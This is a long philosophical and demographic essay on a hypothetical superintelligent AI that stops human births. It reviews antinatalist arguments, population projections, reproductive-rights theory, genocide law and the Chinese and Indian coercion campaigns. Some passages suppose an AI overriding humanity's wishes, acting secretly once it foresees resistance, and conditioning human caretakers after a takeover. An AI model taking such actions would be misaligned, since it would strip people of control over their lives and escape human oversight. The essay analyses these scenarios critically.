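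People use words like "ethics" and "altruism" loosely and in different senses, so a designer who wrote a definition would have to pick one. If the AI learned from examples instead, someone would still have to choose and label them, and the designer would have to decide what the AI should infer from them. An AI that infers values from what people do can never conclude that they are biased, because their behaviour is the standard. An AI that works out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent will find many ways to resolve their inconsistencies. For example, it could reconcile a wish for children with a horror of suffering by giving up either one.

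Gloor concludes that the AI could reach a result most people would fight only if its original instructions allowed it. He thinks people might accept such a result if the AI eventually persuaded them by honest argument that it matched what they cared about on reflection. If it couldn't, they would have to choose between trusting the way they had set up the AI and trusting their own view of what is unacceptable. Someone who trusted their own view could say that the AI had followed one interpretation of what people should value, which its makers had chosen for everybody, instead of really studying human values.

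Metzinger could reply that existence bias would make people resist even a sound argument for their own extinction. But they would resist an unsound one just as firmly, so their resistance is no evidence that the AI is right. The bias also doesn't make the conclusion impossible to grasp, because human antinatalists have reached it without a superintelligence. And wanting to stay alive is different from wanting children, since many people love their lives and don't want a baby.

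Gloor thinks people should be willing to question their values, because earlier generations had serious moral blind spots and ours probably does too. But he also worries about moral "progress" that is unrelated to anything people now care about. The AI's designers have to decide in advance how far it may depart from current values, and a rule that human existence must continue would be one of those decisions.

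### What today's models say about life

Gloor's point about designers has some support from current language models. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two psychological questionnaires to eight models from six companies, ten times each. When asked whether life is fundamentally worthwhile or mostly suffering and limitation to be endured, all eight models chose the optimistic answer. But on an 18-item questionnaire, they rated the world in general as less good and less safe, on average, than 5,171 adults did.

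This pessimism may come from training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained only to predict text with one that Meta had trained further to be a helpful and harmless assistant. The text-prediction version scored within the human range on whether the world is good and safe, while the assistant version scored below it. The comparison covers only one pair of models and can't show which part of the training was responsible. The researchers suggest that a model trained to check every request for harm might come to rate the world as more dangerous.

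The researchers also tried a short prompt based on mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and "boundless care", ideas close to the Buddhist ones Metzinger draws on. The prompt made the models rate the world as safer. This gives no sign that instructing a model to be compassionate makes it view existence more darkly, but these are questionnaire answers, and nobody knows how far they guide behaviour.

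The researchers didn't ask whether people should have children, but Opper, an AI vendor, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 whether to ban childbearing because the world can only get worse, a crude version of the same question. The model answered no, citing falling poverty and child mortality and calling reproductive freedom a fundamental human right. One answer to a leading question is weak evidence even about that model, let alone about what a superintelligence would conclude.

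### Making life better instead

Metzinger describes another way out, which he calls "Scenario 2". Meditation, new drugs or brain technology might make human lives worth living. The superintelligence might redesign people's minds so that their lives had a positive balance, or free them from the opposition between pleasure and pain. He suspects that people would go to war against this too. Redesigning people's minds without their informed consent could also count as killing them by Greenblatt's definition.

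The objection is weaker for new people, because a child born with a mind less prone to misery hasn't lost an earlier self. If the AI can redesign minds, the people it could most easily spare from suffering are those who don't exist yet, which counts against the argument that their births are the problem. In Metzinger's scenario, the superintelligence reaches its conclusion "given its current environment", but its own arrival would change that environment enormously.

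Giving absolute priority to preventing suffering could still rule out these births if the children would feel any pain at all. Gloor thinks that standard is a mistake. He wants a future that as many people as possible can support, with comparatively little suffering and with safeguards against disastrous failure. Universal antinatalism probably wouldn't win such broad support, while Scenario 2 could if its details were attractive enough to people with very different values. If some people's idea of utopia includes rock climbing, with moments of fear and aching muscles, he thinks it would be extremely uncooperative to forbid it.

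Metzinger's second premise covers every sentient creature on Earth, and he notes that wild animals would go on suffering even if all humans became "vegan Buddhas". An AI that followed his argument consistently would have to be concerned about animal births too, because a ban on human births alone would leave most of the suffering in place.

### From "births are bad" to preventing them

Even if every premise were true, the argument would only show that births are bad. People regularly think something is wrong without wanting anyone to stop it by force. In Metzinger's essay, the AI gently presents its research and tries to convince people that it is time to end biological life. He never describes it using force. He does predict that humanity would immediately declare war on it, and in the German version he adds that the AI would foresee this risk. An AI that expected argument and openness to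 fail would have an incentive to act secretly.

An AI concerned only with reducing suffering might reason that a ban on births would hurt billions of living people but spare a far larger number who would otherwise be born. The same reasoning would favour killing everyone painlessly, since the living have suffering ahead of them too. Metzinger's AI is meant to respect people's interests, which is presumably why it wouldn't do this. But many people care about having children almost as much as about staying alive. If respect for their interests rules out killing them for their own good, it should also count heavily against preventing them from having children.

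The AI could reply that a birth affects the child as well as the parents, so preventing one is more like preventing an assault than like overruling someone about her own life. This could justify force only if being born wrongs the child gravely enough to outweigh the value of reproductive freedom. Benatar thinks coming into existence is always a serious harm, but he still defends a qualified legal right to have children, and Shiffrin does not claim that having them is wrong overall.

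## How a world without births would run

If an AI stopped births, for whatever reason, the result would depend mostly on how long people lived. With ordinary lifespans, humanity would die out in about 120 years. If the AI also cured ageing, the last person might die 46,000 years from now.

### With ordinary lifespans

In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) worked out what would have happened if births had ended worldwide in 2024. They divided the world's population into five-year age groups and moved each group forward five years at a time, with no births to refill the youngest group. At each step, they assumed that the same share of each group would survive as had between 2019 and 2024. About 99 per cent of children under five reach the next group, but only 70 per cent of people in their late seventies reach their early eighties.

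The totals below for 20 and 80 years are theirs. The total for 50 years and the later median ages come from applying the same method to their survival rates. Today's median age is a UN figure from StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*.

| Years after the last birth | People alive | Median age | Youngest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 billion | 31 | Newborn |
| 20 | 6.5 billion | 46 | 20 |
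| 50 | 3.4 billion | 65 | 50 |
| 80 | 480 million | 85 | 80 |
| 100 | Well under 28 million | Just over 100 | 100 |
| About 120 | Nobody | – | – |

Swanson and Tayman's method gives a population of 28 million in year 100, which is much too high. It assumes that everyone over 80 has a 49 per cent chance of living another five years, but a centenarian's chances are far worse. They put the end of the human race in 2134 because they assume that nobody lives past 110. If one of the last babies lived to 122, the record age, humanity would last until 2146. They used US Census Bureau data, but UN data gave them almost the same totals after 40 and 60 years.

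Better medicine could keep many more people alive into their nineties without much delaying the last person's death. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, on Lifespan.io, the two demographers say that survival after age 100 has not improved significantly in 80 years.

For the first couple of decades, the world might seem to be doing well. The share of people aged 20 to 64 would rise from 57 to 81 per cent, and soon none of them would have young children to look after. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* calls a milder version of this the "demographic dividend", a period when a country's economy can grow faster because an unusually large share of its people are of working age. But 50 years after the last birth, nobody would be under 50, and there would be only about one person aged 50 to 64 for each person of 65 or over, compared with five to six people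 of working age today.

Funerals would become much more common. About one person in 130 dies each year now, but about one in 30 would die each year between the fortieth and sixtieth years of a ban on births.

Swanson and Tayman think humanity would effectively be gone by 2089, when the youngest person would be 65 and nobody would be left to support the old. Their survival rates imply that about 1.8 billion people would still be alive that year. If an AI ran the farms and hospitals, most of them could live out their lives, but they would depend completely on the system that had left them without children or grandchildren to look after them.

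### The end of childhood

Childhood would disappear in stages. Maternity wards would close within a year, primary schools after about twelve years and secondary schools after eighteen. Nearly a third of the world's people are now under 20, and much of what adults do is for them. Childless adults would notice the change too, because they would have no young nieces, pupils or neighbours' children.

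In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), no babies have been born for a quarter of a century. The last people born, known as Omegas, have grown up beautiful, pampered and cruel. Real adults might well spoil the last children they would ever see, too.

The last people born would be the youngest people in every workplace for as long as they worked. Universities, churches, courts and family firms depend on younger people taking over. Machines could do the work, but the members would still have to decide whether to close the institution or leave it to the AI.

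Women can have children naturally until roughly the age of 49, so an AI that decided to allow births again 50 years after the last one would need stored eggs or a way to make new ones.

### If the AI cures ageing

Suppose instead that nobody ages and everyone has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, whether from an accident, violence or some remaining disease. That is roughly a young adult's risk in a rich country today. If the risk never changes, and one person's death doesn't make another's more likely, the number of people alive after t years is:

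N(t) = 8 billion × e^(−t/2,000)

People would live another 2,000 years on average. Half would be dead after 2,000 × ln 2 years, or about 1,390. The expected number alive would fall to one after 2,000 × ln(8 billion) years, or about 46,000.

| Years after the last birth | People alive |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 billion |
| 1,390 | 4 billion |
| 10,000 | 54 million |
| 20,000 | 360,000 |
| 30,000 | 2,400 |
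| 46,000 | About one |

Halving the yearly risk would double all these times, and a superintelligence could probably prevent most accidents. But the formula also leaves out disasters that kill a large part of the population at once, which would be hard to avoid for 46,000 years.

Differences in age would stop mattering. A thousand years after the last birth, the youngest person would be 1,000 and the oldest a little over 1,100. Jobs would rarely open up because someone had died. A court of nine judges appointed for life would have a vacancy about once every 220 years.

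Some evidence suggests that new ideas would arrive more slowly in a world without births. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened after eminent life scientists died early in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with them published markedly more. Term limits could free up jobs without anyone dying, but the newcomers would be as old as the people they replaced.

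Curing ageing wouldn't force an AI to limit births, at least for a long time. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010), in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*, projected that Sweden's population would grow by only 22 per cent over a century if people stopped ageing at 60. According to More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, the population would otherwise have fallen by a third, and the median lifespan in this projection rose to 134 years for men and 180 for women.

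Growth was slow because Swedish women have fewer than two children on average. If women have 1.5 children each, every generation is about three-quarters the size of the one before. The sum 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … comes to 4, so the population could never exceed four times the size of the first generation, even if nobody died.

The worldwide average is 2.25 births per woman, which is too high for such a ceiling. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) describes a global model in which the population reaches 14.8 billion by 2100 if ageing ends and 10.1 billion if it doesn't. A superintelligence would have decades to prepare for the extra 4.7 billion people.

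### One birth for each death

At the same death rate, a birth quota that kept the population at 8 billion would allow 4 million births a year. The world now has about 133 million a year, based on the birth rate in INED's *All countries*, a table of UN data from the French demographic institute. The quota would be smaller than the number of babies born to mothers under 18 in 2024, which was 4.7 million according to the United Nations.

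With today's life expectancy, a constant population of 8 billion would need about 110 million births a year in the long run, so the quota would make much less difference. If the AI cured ageing, only about 72 million people would be under 18, fewer than one in a hundred, and many adults could go years without meeting a child.

A couple would still have two children on average over a 2,000-year life. But if everyone paired off, the 4 billion couples would need about 1,000 years to have one child each. The average wait would be around 500 years, or somewhat less because some people would die while waiting.

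Even so, there would always be some children, and some adults who had grown up after the takeover.

### Whether life would keep its point

An AI could feed and care for everyone and still leave them with much less to live for. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that much of what people care about depends on their confidence that others will live after them. He calls those later lives "the afterlife", in a non-religious sense.

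The philosopher Scheffler begins with a doomsday scenario in which you live a normal life, but an asteroid destroys the Earth 30 days after your death. Most people would find this horrifying, but perhaps only because people they love would die. He therefore turns to the infertility scenario in *The Children of Men*, where everyone now alive has a normal lifespan and nobody comes after them. A birth ban with ordinary lifespans would have the same effect.

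In *Death and the Afterlife*, the 2013 book based on his lectures, Samuel Scheffler expects people in a world without births to suffer "apathy, anomie, and despair". They would lose interest in cancer research, political reform, new infrastructure and other work whose benefits come slowly. He thinks art, history and philosophy might also suffer, because people who do this work assume it will have an audience and often see themselves as preserving a tradition for later generations. Even food and sex might lose some of their appeal.

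People carry on knowing that everyone now alive will die, but the thought that nobody will replace them would be devastating. Scheffler infers that, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

Several philosophers think Scheffler exaggerates how much would lose its value. In the book's commentaries, Harry Frankfurt points out that people value music and friendship for their own sake, and Susan Wolf suggests that people could still find purpose in looking after each other. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, also argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios. They seem right about friendship and pleasures such as dinner. Scheffler's case is much stronger for a cancer researcher whose treatment won't be ready until everyone has died.

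Mark Johnston, reviewing the book for Boston Review, points out that humanity will end some day whatever happens. If each generation's life gets its point from the next, the last generation's life has no point, which undermines the generation before it, and so on back to ours. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme. Scheffler could reply that only the next few generations matter much to anyone's projects, which would explain why people don't worry much about the death of the sun. But that reply doesn't help the people living under a ban, who would be the last generation.

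It is also unclear how much of the gloom in James's novel comes from having no successors. Her characters face an old age with too few people to care for them, and the state arranges mass drownings of the elderly. A capable AI would remove that fear. Nobody in the novel is to blame for the infertility, whereas people under a ban would know who had imposed it and that it could be lifted. They might therefore be angry rather than listless like James's characters.

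### Whether Scheffler's argument survives a cure for ageing

Much of the argument weakens if people live for 2,000 years, because humanity would then have a long future even without new people. A researcher could begin a 300-year project and expect to see the result. A composer would have billions of listeners, and the people who cared about a tradition could keep it going themselves.

Hiller (2023) objects in *Valuing the "afterlife"* that in the infertility scenario of *The Children of Men*, the present generation dies and no successors arrive, so people's reaction to it can't show which loss matters more. A ban on births in a world where ageing has been cured is a useful test because it involves only the second loss. If people in that world carried on much as before, what they had needed was for humanity to continue, and the unborn strangers would have mattered less than Scheffler thinks.

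In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) agrees with Scheffler that people can reasonably care more about humanity's future than about themselves, but he attributes this to their attachment to humanity rather than to what they contribute to it. Someone with that attachment might be content if humanity's present members lived on, but someone who wanted to teach the next generation would not be.

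In the same book, Scheffler also argues that living forever would undermine what people value, because careers, friendships and choices get much of their importance from limited time. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought an endless life would become unbearably boring. So in Scheffler's view, people need to die and need others to live after them, and banning births after curing ageing would take away most of both.

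But people who lived for 2,000 years would still have limited time. They would have to choose how to spend it, and any year could be their last. In an article on boredom for Oxford University Press's blog, Scheffler notes that if Williams is right, mortals already face the underlying difficulty, which is that people want to go on living largely to lose themselves in something else. That makes boredom a weaker objection to long lives in particular.

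The cure would also only postpone the infertility scenario. After 30,000 years, 2,400 people would be left, and they would have seen nearly everyone they had ever known die. They would have much the same reasons to despair as James's characters.

### People who already live without children

Nobody has observed a world without births, and Scheffler's prediction rests on a novel and on how readers think they would react. The closest evidence comes from people who live without children while other people still have them.

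In the Japanese village of Nagoro, the school closed in 2012 after its last two pupils left. Motoko Rich, reporting for the *New York Times* in 2019, found just over two dozen adults there and about 350 life-sized dolls. A resident, Tsukimi Ayano, had started making the dolls, and some sit at desks in the old classrooms. The villagers hadn't become apathetic, although the dolls in the school suggest that they missed the children. Nagoro differs from a world without births, however, because most of its young people had moved away and the villagers knew that other places still had children.

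The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, arrived in America from England in 1774. They had several thousand members at their height in the nineteenth century and have had only two or three in recent years. They farmed, wrote thousands of hymns and made furniture that museums now collect. Their history shows that people can lead busy, purposeful lives in a community without births. However, the Shakers chose celibacy, believed in heaven and had young people around them because they took in orphans and converts. Their numbers collapsed when too few newcomers joined.

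The monks of Mount Athos in Greece have kept their communities going for more than a thousand years by recruiting from outside. Under a worldwide ban on births, there would be no young recruits left anywhere within a few decades.

Research on involuntary childlessness is a better guide to how individuals would cope. In *Do Children Make You Happier?*, Sofia Gameiro and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 7,000 Dutch women 11 to 17 years after starting fertility treatment. About 6 per cent still wished for a child or for more children. These women were up to 2.8 times as likely to have clinically significant mental health problems as women who no longer wished for one.

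The study suggests that most people who can't have the children they want come to terms with it, while a minority suffer for many years. It can't show that the lasting wish for children caused the poor mental health, since depression may also make it harder to let go of that wish. Most of the women in the survey eventually became mothers, so the 6 per cent figure would probably be much higher under a ban.

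Childless people in a world without births wouldn't see their friends having babies. But they couldn't adopt a child, teach children or help bring up a niece, which is how many people now have children in their lives. They would also be childless because of someone else's decision.

### Whether people would rebel

In the 2025 essay about humans kept as an AI's caretakers, A. Nobody identifies the limit on children as the most likely cause of revolt. The AI has practical reasons to make the caretakers happy. Happy caretakers are less likely to sabotage machines, and they will work to protect a system that gives them everything they have.

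The AI in this scenario mostly avoids force. It also avoids tampering much with the caretakers' brains, because that might destroy the ability to improvise that makes them useful in an emergency. Instead, it brings them up in comfort and keeps them from learning about any other way of life. According to A. Nobody, after a few generations the caretakers would be unable to imagine life without the AI and would police each other.

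The wish for children might survive all this conditioning. A. Nobody considers several ways to manage it:

- **Drugs or genetic changes** could weaken the wish, but might also make people worse at solving problems.
- **Artificial wombs** could separate reproduction from family life, but might leave people feeling that their lives meant little.
- **Permits**, awarded by lottery or for good service, would give people a reason to cooperate, but those who were refused might become bitter.

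If none of these worked well enough, the AI would have to live with the unrest or end natural reproduction altogether. The writer A. Nobody suspects that even a superintelligence couldn't remove the resistance completely.

The argument is speculative, as its author, A. Nobody, admits. A. Nobody calls the essay weak and doesn't believe that humans would survive a superintelligence at all. The essay drew only ten comments, many of them an exchange between A. Nobody and one reader. The reader thought that some controlled but meaningful form of reproduction might be more stable than suppression, and A. Nobody agreed that total suppression could cause more problems than it solved.

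Conditioning of this kind also needs new generations, so it could work under a quota but not under a full ban. If births stopped completely, nobody would grow up knowing only the AI's rule. Everyone old enough to remember life before the takeover would go on remembering it, possibly for thousands of years if the AI had cured ageing.

If people had ordinary lifespans, the AI could wait for humanity to die out. Twenty years into a ban, half the population would be over 46. After 50 years, even a successful revolt couldn't bring back natural births, so people who wanted to resist would have the most to gain by acting early.

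## Freedom to have children and what a ban would take away

Anyone who rebelled against a birth ban would probably say the AI had violated a right. The legal scholar John Robertson wrote the best-known defence of that right in *Children of Choice* (1994). He called it procreative liberty, meaning the freedom to have children or to avoid having them. His main reason, quoted in *Pushing the boundaries*, an article on womb transplants, was that reproduction is central to people's identity, dignity and sense of meaning. He thought a government could limit the right only for a very good reason, such as preventing substantial harm to others.

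American courts were slow to recognise a freedom to have children. The Supreme Court's first cases on reproduction were about limiting it (Robertson, 2012), and in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Court upheld the mandatory sterilisation of people the state called mentally defective. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), it struck down a law that sterilised some repeat criminals, and described procreation as a basic civil right.

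### What the freedom protects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) gives two main grounds for a right to have children: people's authority over their own bodies and major decisions, and their strong interest in creating, bearing and raising a child. A ban could deny people both, along with other things many of them care about, such as passing on their genes and having some share in the future.

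Forced sterilisation and forced abortion plainly violate people's control of their bodies. A gentler AI might put a harmless contraceptive in the water, but it would still be altering people without their consent. No substitute child could make up for that, because the objection is to the interference itself. But a ban need not violate people's control of their bodies. If people relied on frozen embryos and artificial wombs, the AI could stop births by switching off the wombs, without touching anybody.

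Adoption does much better at satisfying the wish to raise a child. The philosopher Tina Rulli argues that it can provide all the central goods of parenthood, while others reply that adoptive parents may miss out on pregnancy and the first weeks with a newborn. Under a total ban, though, there would be no children left to adopt within eighteen years.

The supply of artificial children wouldn't run out. If they were conscious, needed their parents and grew up, people who raised them would get much of what parents want. But an AI that banned births because life contains suffering would have the same objection to making conscious robots, so it could offer only unconscious imitations. Hannan and Leland (2018), whom the encyclopedia cites, also doubt that the value of being a parent can justify creating someone so vulnerable to the parent. That doubt seems even more serious when an AI designs a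 needy child to console an adult.

Passing on their genes may matter less to parents than people suppose. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a treatment that replaces a child's DNA with other molecular machinery, preventing all illness without changing the child's personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most parents would eventually want it. They add that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, which would be odd if people were desperate to spread their genes. Still, many couples go through years of fertility treatment before they consider adoption, probably only partly because adopting is expensive and slow. An artificial child could resemble its parents without sharing their DNA, which might be enough for some parents.

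The wish for a share in the future is more personal than the concern for humanity that Scheffler describes. People want their own family, language or faith to continue. Adopted children can carry these on, and perhaps artificial children could too.

The encyclopedia distinguishes a negative right to have children, which forbids others to interfere, from a positive right to their help. A birth ban violates the negative right. Uploaded people would need the AI's help to have children at all, so they would have a complaint if it refused only if they had the positive right. Robertson's appeal to the interest in raising a child could support that right, but an appeal to control of one's body could not.

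### Hardin's shared pasture

The best arguments for limiting births rest on the harm that a growing population does to everyone else. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but the whole village shares the damage from overgrazing.

Suppose an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does damage c, which n herdsmen share equally. The owner gains 1 − c/n, while the group gains 1 − c. With 100 herdsmen and damage of 5, the owner is better off by 0.95 and the group is worse off by 4. Every herdsman has the same reason to add another animal, so together they ruin the pasture.

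The economist Fischel notes that Hardin's main target was population growth, and one of Hardin's headings calls the freedom to breed "intolerable". He reasoned that parents enjoy their child while everyone shares the crowding. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His examples include taxes and parking meters, which make a choice more expensive without forbidding it.

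Birth rates haven't followed his model very well. Women averaged about five children when he wrote and average 2.25 now, and much of that fall happened in countries that never limited family size. Parents pay a large part of what a child costs, and most children grow up to do useful work.

An AI overlord would also fail Hardin's test, because the people affected wouldn't have agreed to the limit. He says coercion needn't mean arbitrary decisions by distant and irresponsible bureaucrats, but an AI that nobody can overrule comes close to that description. If it kept billions of galaxies for itself and left humanity one planet, it would have created the shortage it was using to justify the limit.

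### Conly's argument for one child

The philosopher Sarah Conly (2016), in *One child*, a summary of her book of the same name, makes a more careful case. It goes roughly like this:

1. Population growth will probably do great harm to present and future people.
2. A right to have children must rest either on what people need for a decent life or on their freedom to live by their own values.
3. One child is enough to meet the need.
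4. Freedom to live by your own values doesn't cover actions that do devastating harm.
5. So, while the harm lasts, nobody has a right to more than one child.
6. A government may therefore discourage people from having more, as long as it doesn't violate rights they do have.

Conly made clear in *Overpopulation and the Right to Childbearing* (2015) that her argument depends on the harm being likely. She relied on a United Nations projection of 11.2 billion people by 2100. The UN's 2024 projections have the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so her first premise looks weaker now, though 10 billion people could still do a lot of damage.

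Conly defends the third premise by comparing children with food. People have a right to basic nourishment but not to lobster and champagne, and a family with one child is still a family. In *One Child*, his review of the book, Trevor Hedberg lists three interests she considers: having biological offspring, having a family, and being treated as equally worthy of having one. A couple with one child can satisfy all three. *Beyond the one-child policy*, a reply to Conly, calls for a richer account of people's interests.

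Travis Rieder's review, *Sarah Conly, One Child*, finds her account of these interests convincing but attacks the fourth premise. In a world of 7.3 billion people, one more child makes virtually no difference, so he thinks the harm can't be what limits a particular couple's freedom. Climate change is harmful only because billions of people contribute to it. The philosopher John Nolt has calculated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two future people, but Rieder doesn't think responsibility for harm can be calculated that way. His objection seems right about a single couple but is weaker against a law, which affects millions of births that together could do serious harm.

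Under the sixth premise, Conly would allow education, free contraception, tax penalties and fines, but not forced abortion or sterilisation. A government may not violate people's bodies to stop them doing something they have no right to do, just as a landowner may not shoot a trespasser. Rieder adds that coercion is justified only if milder measures would fail, and he suspects they might work about as well as coercion. Hedberg worries that a global policy would fall mainly on African countries, where birth rates are highest, and would imply that their people need more control than others.

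Even if Conly is right about everything, her argument doesn't support a total ban, because it allows each couple one child. A ban would treat everyone as equally worthy to have a family, but it would do so by preventing everyone from having one. A limit of one child per couple would be enough to rule out endless growth, since the population could at most double even if nobody ever died. Conly also expects the limit to be temporary, with couples returning to an average of two children once the population has fallen far enough.

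An overlord might try to exploit Conly's doubt that anyone needs a child to live decently. She notes that many childless people flourish, and she grants the need only for the sake of argument. Without that concession, people's freedom to live by their own values would still protect a first child unless that child did devastating harm. A superintelligence that can run the world would find it hard to show that a first child would do such harm, or that it had no milder way to prevent it.

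Other liberal philosophers who accept limits on family size don't come much closer to supporting a ban. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes two. Michael Bayles ranks the freedom to have children below the right to a minimally decent quality of life, and Onora O'Neill thinks people exercise that freedom only if they intend to give the child a life at least normal for their society. If a superintelligence supplied everyone's needs, nearly all parents could meet both standards.

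### Long life in exchange for children

In the most appealing version of the overlord scenario, people can live for centuries in exchange for not having children. The philosopher John K. Davis defends a policy of this kind, which he calls Forced Choice, in *New Methuselahs* (2018), and explains it more briefly in Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*. Under this policy, people who accept life-extending treatment must limit their reproduction, while people who decline it may have as many children as they like.

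Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour projected what would happen if a billion people lived to 150 on average. With 1.5 children per woman, the population triples in 125 years. Adding up the shrinking generations, as for Sweden, gives the same result, because about four new generations arrive in that time and 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ is about 3. Davis is wrong that the population then stays at 3 billion indefinitely, because shrinking generations can't replace the larger ones once those start to die. With half a child per woman, the population grows by a third and then declines.

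He gives two justifications. The first is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets a government restrict people's liberty to stop them harming others. The people at risk here include those who can't afford longer lives or don't want them. The second is consent, since anyone who takes the treatment has accepted the limit that comes with it.

People might object that they never agreed to face such a choice, and that losing either option harms them. Davis answers that not getting what you want isn't in itself a harm; otherwise a ban on drunk driving would harm people who like to drive drunk. He also suggests that the right to life may cover only the medical help needed to reach a normal lifespan. If he is wrong, he thinks the question is whether a population crisis would be worse than disappointing the people who want both.

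In his review *New Methuselahs*, Nicholas Agar criticises the claim in Davis's book that turning down life extension is a kind of suicide. Agar thinks someone could rationally prefer a recognisably human life, from infancy to old age, much as a climber might accept a high risk of death to reach the top of Everest. Davis's argument from consent for Forced Choice works better if Agar is right, because if declining were a kind of suicide, the offer would be "your children or your life", and few people would call that a free choice.

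An AI that stopped everyone's ageing and then banned births could not claim that people had traded children for long lives, because nobody could have declined the trade and chosen an ordinary life with a family. The AI could still appeal to the harm principle, but that supports only as much restriction as the danger requires. Davis projects that even keeping population growth to a third would require an average of half a child per woman, not zero.

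If people could decline the offer to stop ageing in exchange for not having children, some would age, raise families and die, and their children would face the same choice. The AI would then be offering an inducement rather than imposing a ban. People who accepted would also have to be free to change their minds, since someone who accepts at 25 might badly want a child at 300. The AI could let her have one if she started ageing again.

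The fairness of requiring people to give up having children in exchange for what the AI provides also depends on whether the AI needs to impose that condition. A doctor with an unlimited supply of a cheap cure who gave it only to patients who agreed to sterilisation would be abusing her position, even if every patient signed a consent form.

In *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, Davis considers a different objection, that societies shouldn't extend lives because they would probably fail to enforce limits on reproduction. A superintelligence that could prevent any birth could enforce those limits, but as enforcement becomes easier, it depends less on people's consent.

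### Human rights and genocide law

International law already addresses who decides how many children people have. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to marry and found a family. The Proclamation of Tehran, adopted by a UN human rights conference in 1968, says that parents have a basic right to decide "freely and responsibly" on the number and spacing of their children. Governments have argued about how much "responsibly" allows them to ask of parents, but it can hardly allow someone else to set the number at zero. However, the proclamation isn't a binding treaty, and human rights law mainly places duties on states.

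The Genocide Convention (1948) is binding, and Article II(d) covers "measures intended to prevent births within the group". In the *Akayesu* judgment of 1998, the UN tribunal for Rwanda gave sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage as examples. Most of the ways an AI might stop births would therefore fit the article's description.

But the act is genocide only if whoever does it intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". Courts have taken "as such" to mean that the perpetrator targets people because they belong to the group. An AI that stopped births everywhere wouldn't be targeting people for their nationality, ethnicity, race or religion, and humanity as a whole isn't one of the four kinds of group.

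A prosecutor could reply that anyone who intends to end humanity must also intend to end the Welsh. This is a reasonable argument against an antinatalist AI that wants the species to die out, although it stretches the words "as such". It is much weaker against an AI that cures ageing and stops births to save space, because every group would survive for thousands of years. The article would fit best if the AI let some peoples have children and not others.

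Crimes against humanity may be a better match. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, counts enforced sterilisation as one when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, even if there is no intent to destroy a group. But the court's definition excludes birth control whose effects aren't permanent in practice, so an AI that used a reversible contraceptive might have a defence.

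It is also unclear who could be prosecuted. The court can try only human beings, and the Genocide Convention provides for punishing rulers, officials and private individuals. The people who built the AI would probably lack the necessary intent, since a takeover happens against their wishes. Doctors or officials who knowingly helped enforce the ban would be easier to charge.

States might bear some responsibility too. In 2007, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, and said the duty begins when a state learns of a serious risk. One could argue that a government that ignored warnings about a dangerous AI had failed in the same way, but the argument would hold only if the birth ban counted as genocide. Even then, no court could enforce the judgment after a takeover.

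### What happened in China and India

China introduced its one-child policy around 1980 and ended it at the start of 2016. Song Jian, a missile scientist, was one of its main advocates. His team projected that China could have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. Couples who broke the rules faced heavy fines. In 1983 alone, the health ministry recorded about 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, many of them carried out under pressure or by force.

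Officials went further than the published rules allowed, and some were still doing so decades later. In 2012, officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei, who was seven months pregnant, to have an abortion after her family failed to pay a fine. Many couples aborted girls because they wanted their permitted child to be a boy. By the mid-2000s, about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural figure of around 105. Conly blames sexism for this rather than the policy, and India, which never had a one-child limit, also has too few girls, but the limit surely increased the pressure on couples to choose.

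China's one-child policy may have prevented far fewer births than the 400 million that Chinese officials claimed. In *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015), Whyte, Wang and Cai reject that figure and point out that most of the fall in fertility came before the policy. Women had nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, although the government was already pressing them to have fewer. Rieder notes that the policy brought fertility down only to about 1.6, which is similar to the rate in many European countries without such a policy.

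India's campaign was shorter and more frantic. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, and her government set sterilisation targets and passed them down to states, districts and even schoolteachers. Officials withheld salaries, licences and ration cards from people who refused, and in some villages the police rounded men up. The Shah Commission, which investigated after the emergency ended, counted nearly 11 million sterilisations in two years, more than 8 million of them in the second year, when the target was 4.3 million. It also recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised.

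Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost, partly because voters hated the sterilisation campaign. Sterilisations fell to under a million the following year.

These programmes show how easily coercion spreads once officials have targets to meet. It fell hardest on people with little money or influence, and the men who ran the Indian campaign lost track of whom they were sterilising. The programmes also show how far people will go to have a child. Some Chinese parents hid their extra children from the authorities, and in 2010 about 13 million people in China had no official registration, many because their births had broken the rules.

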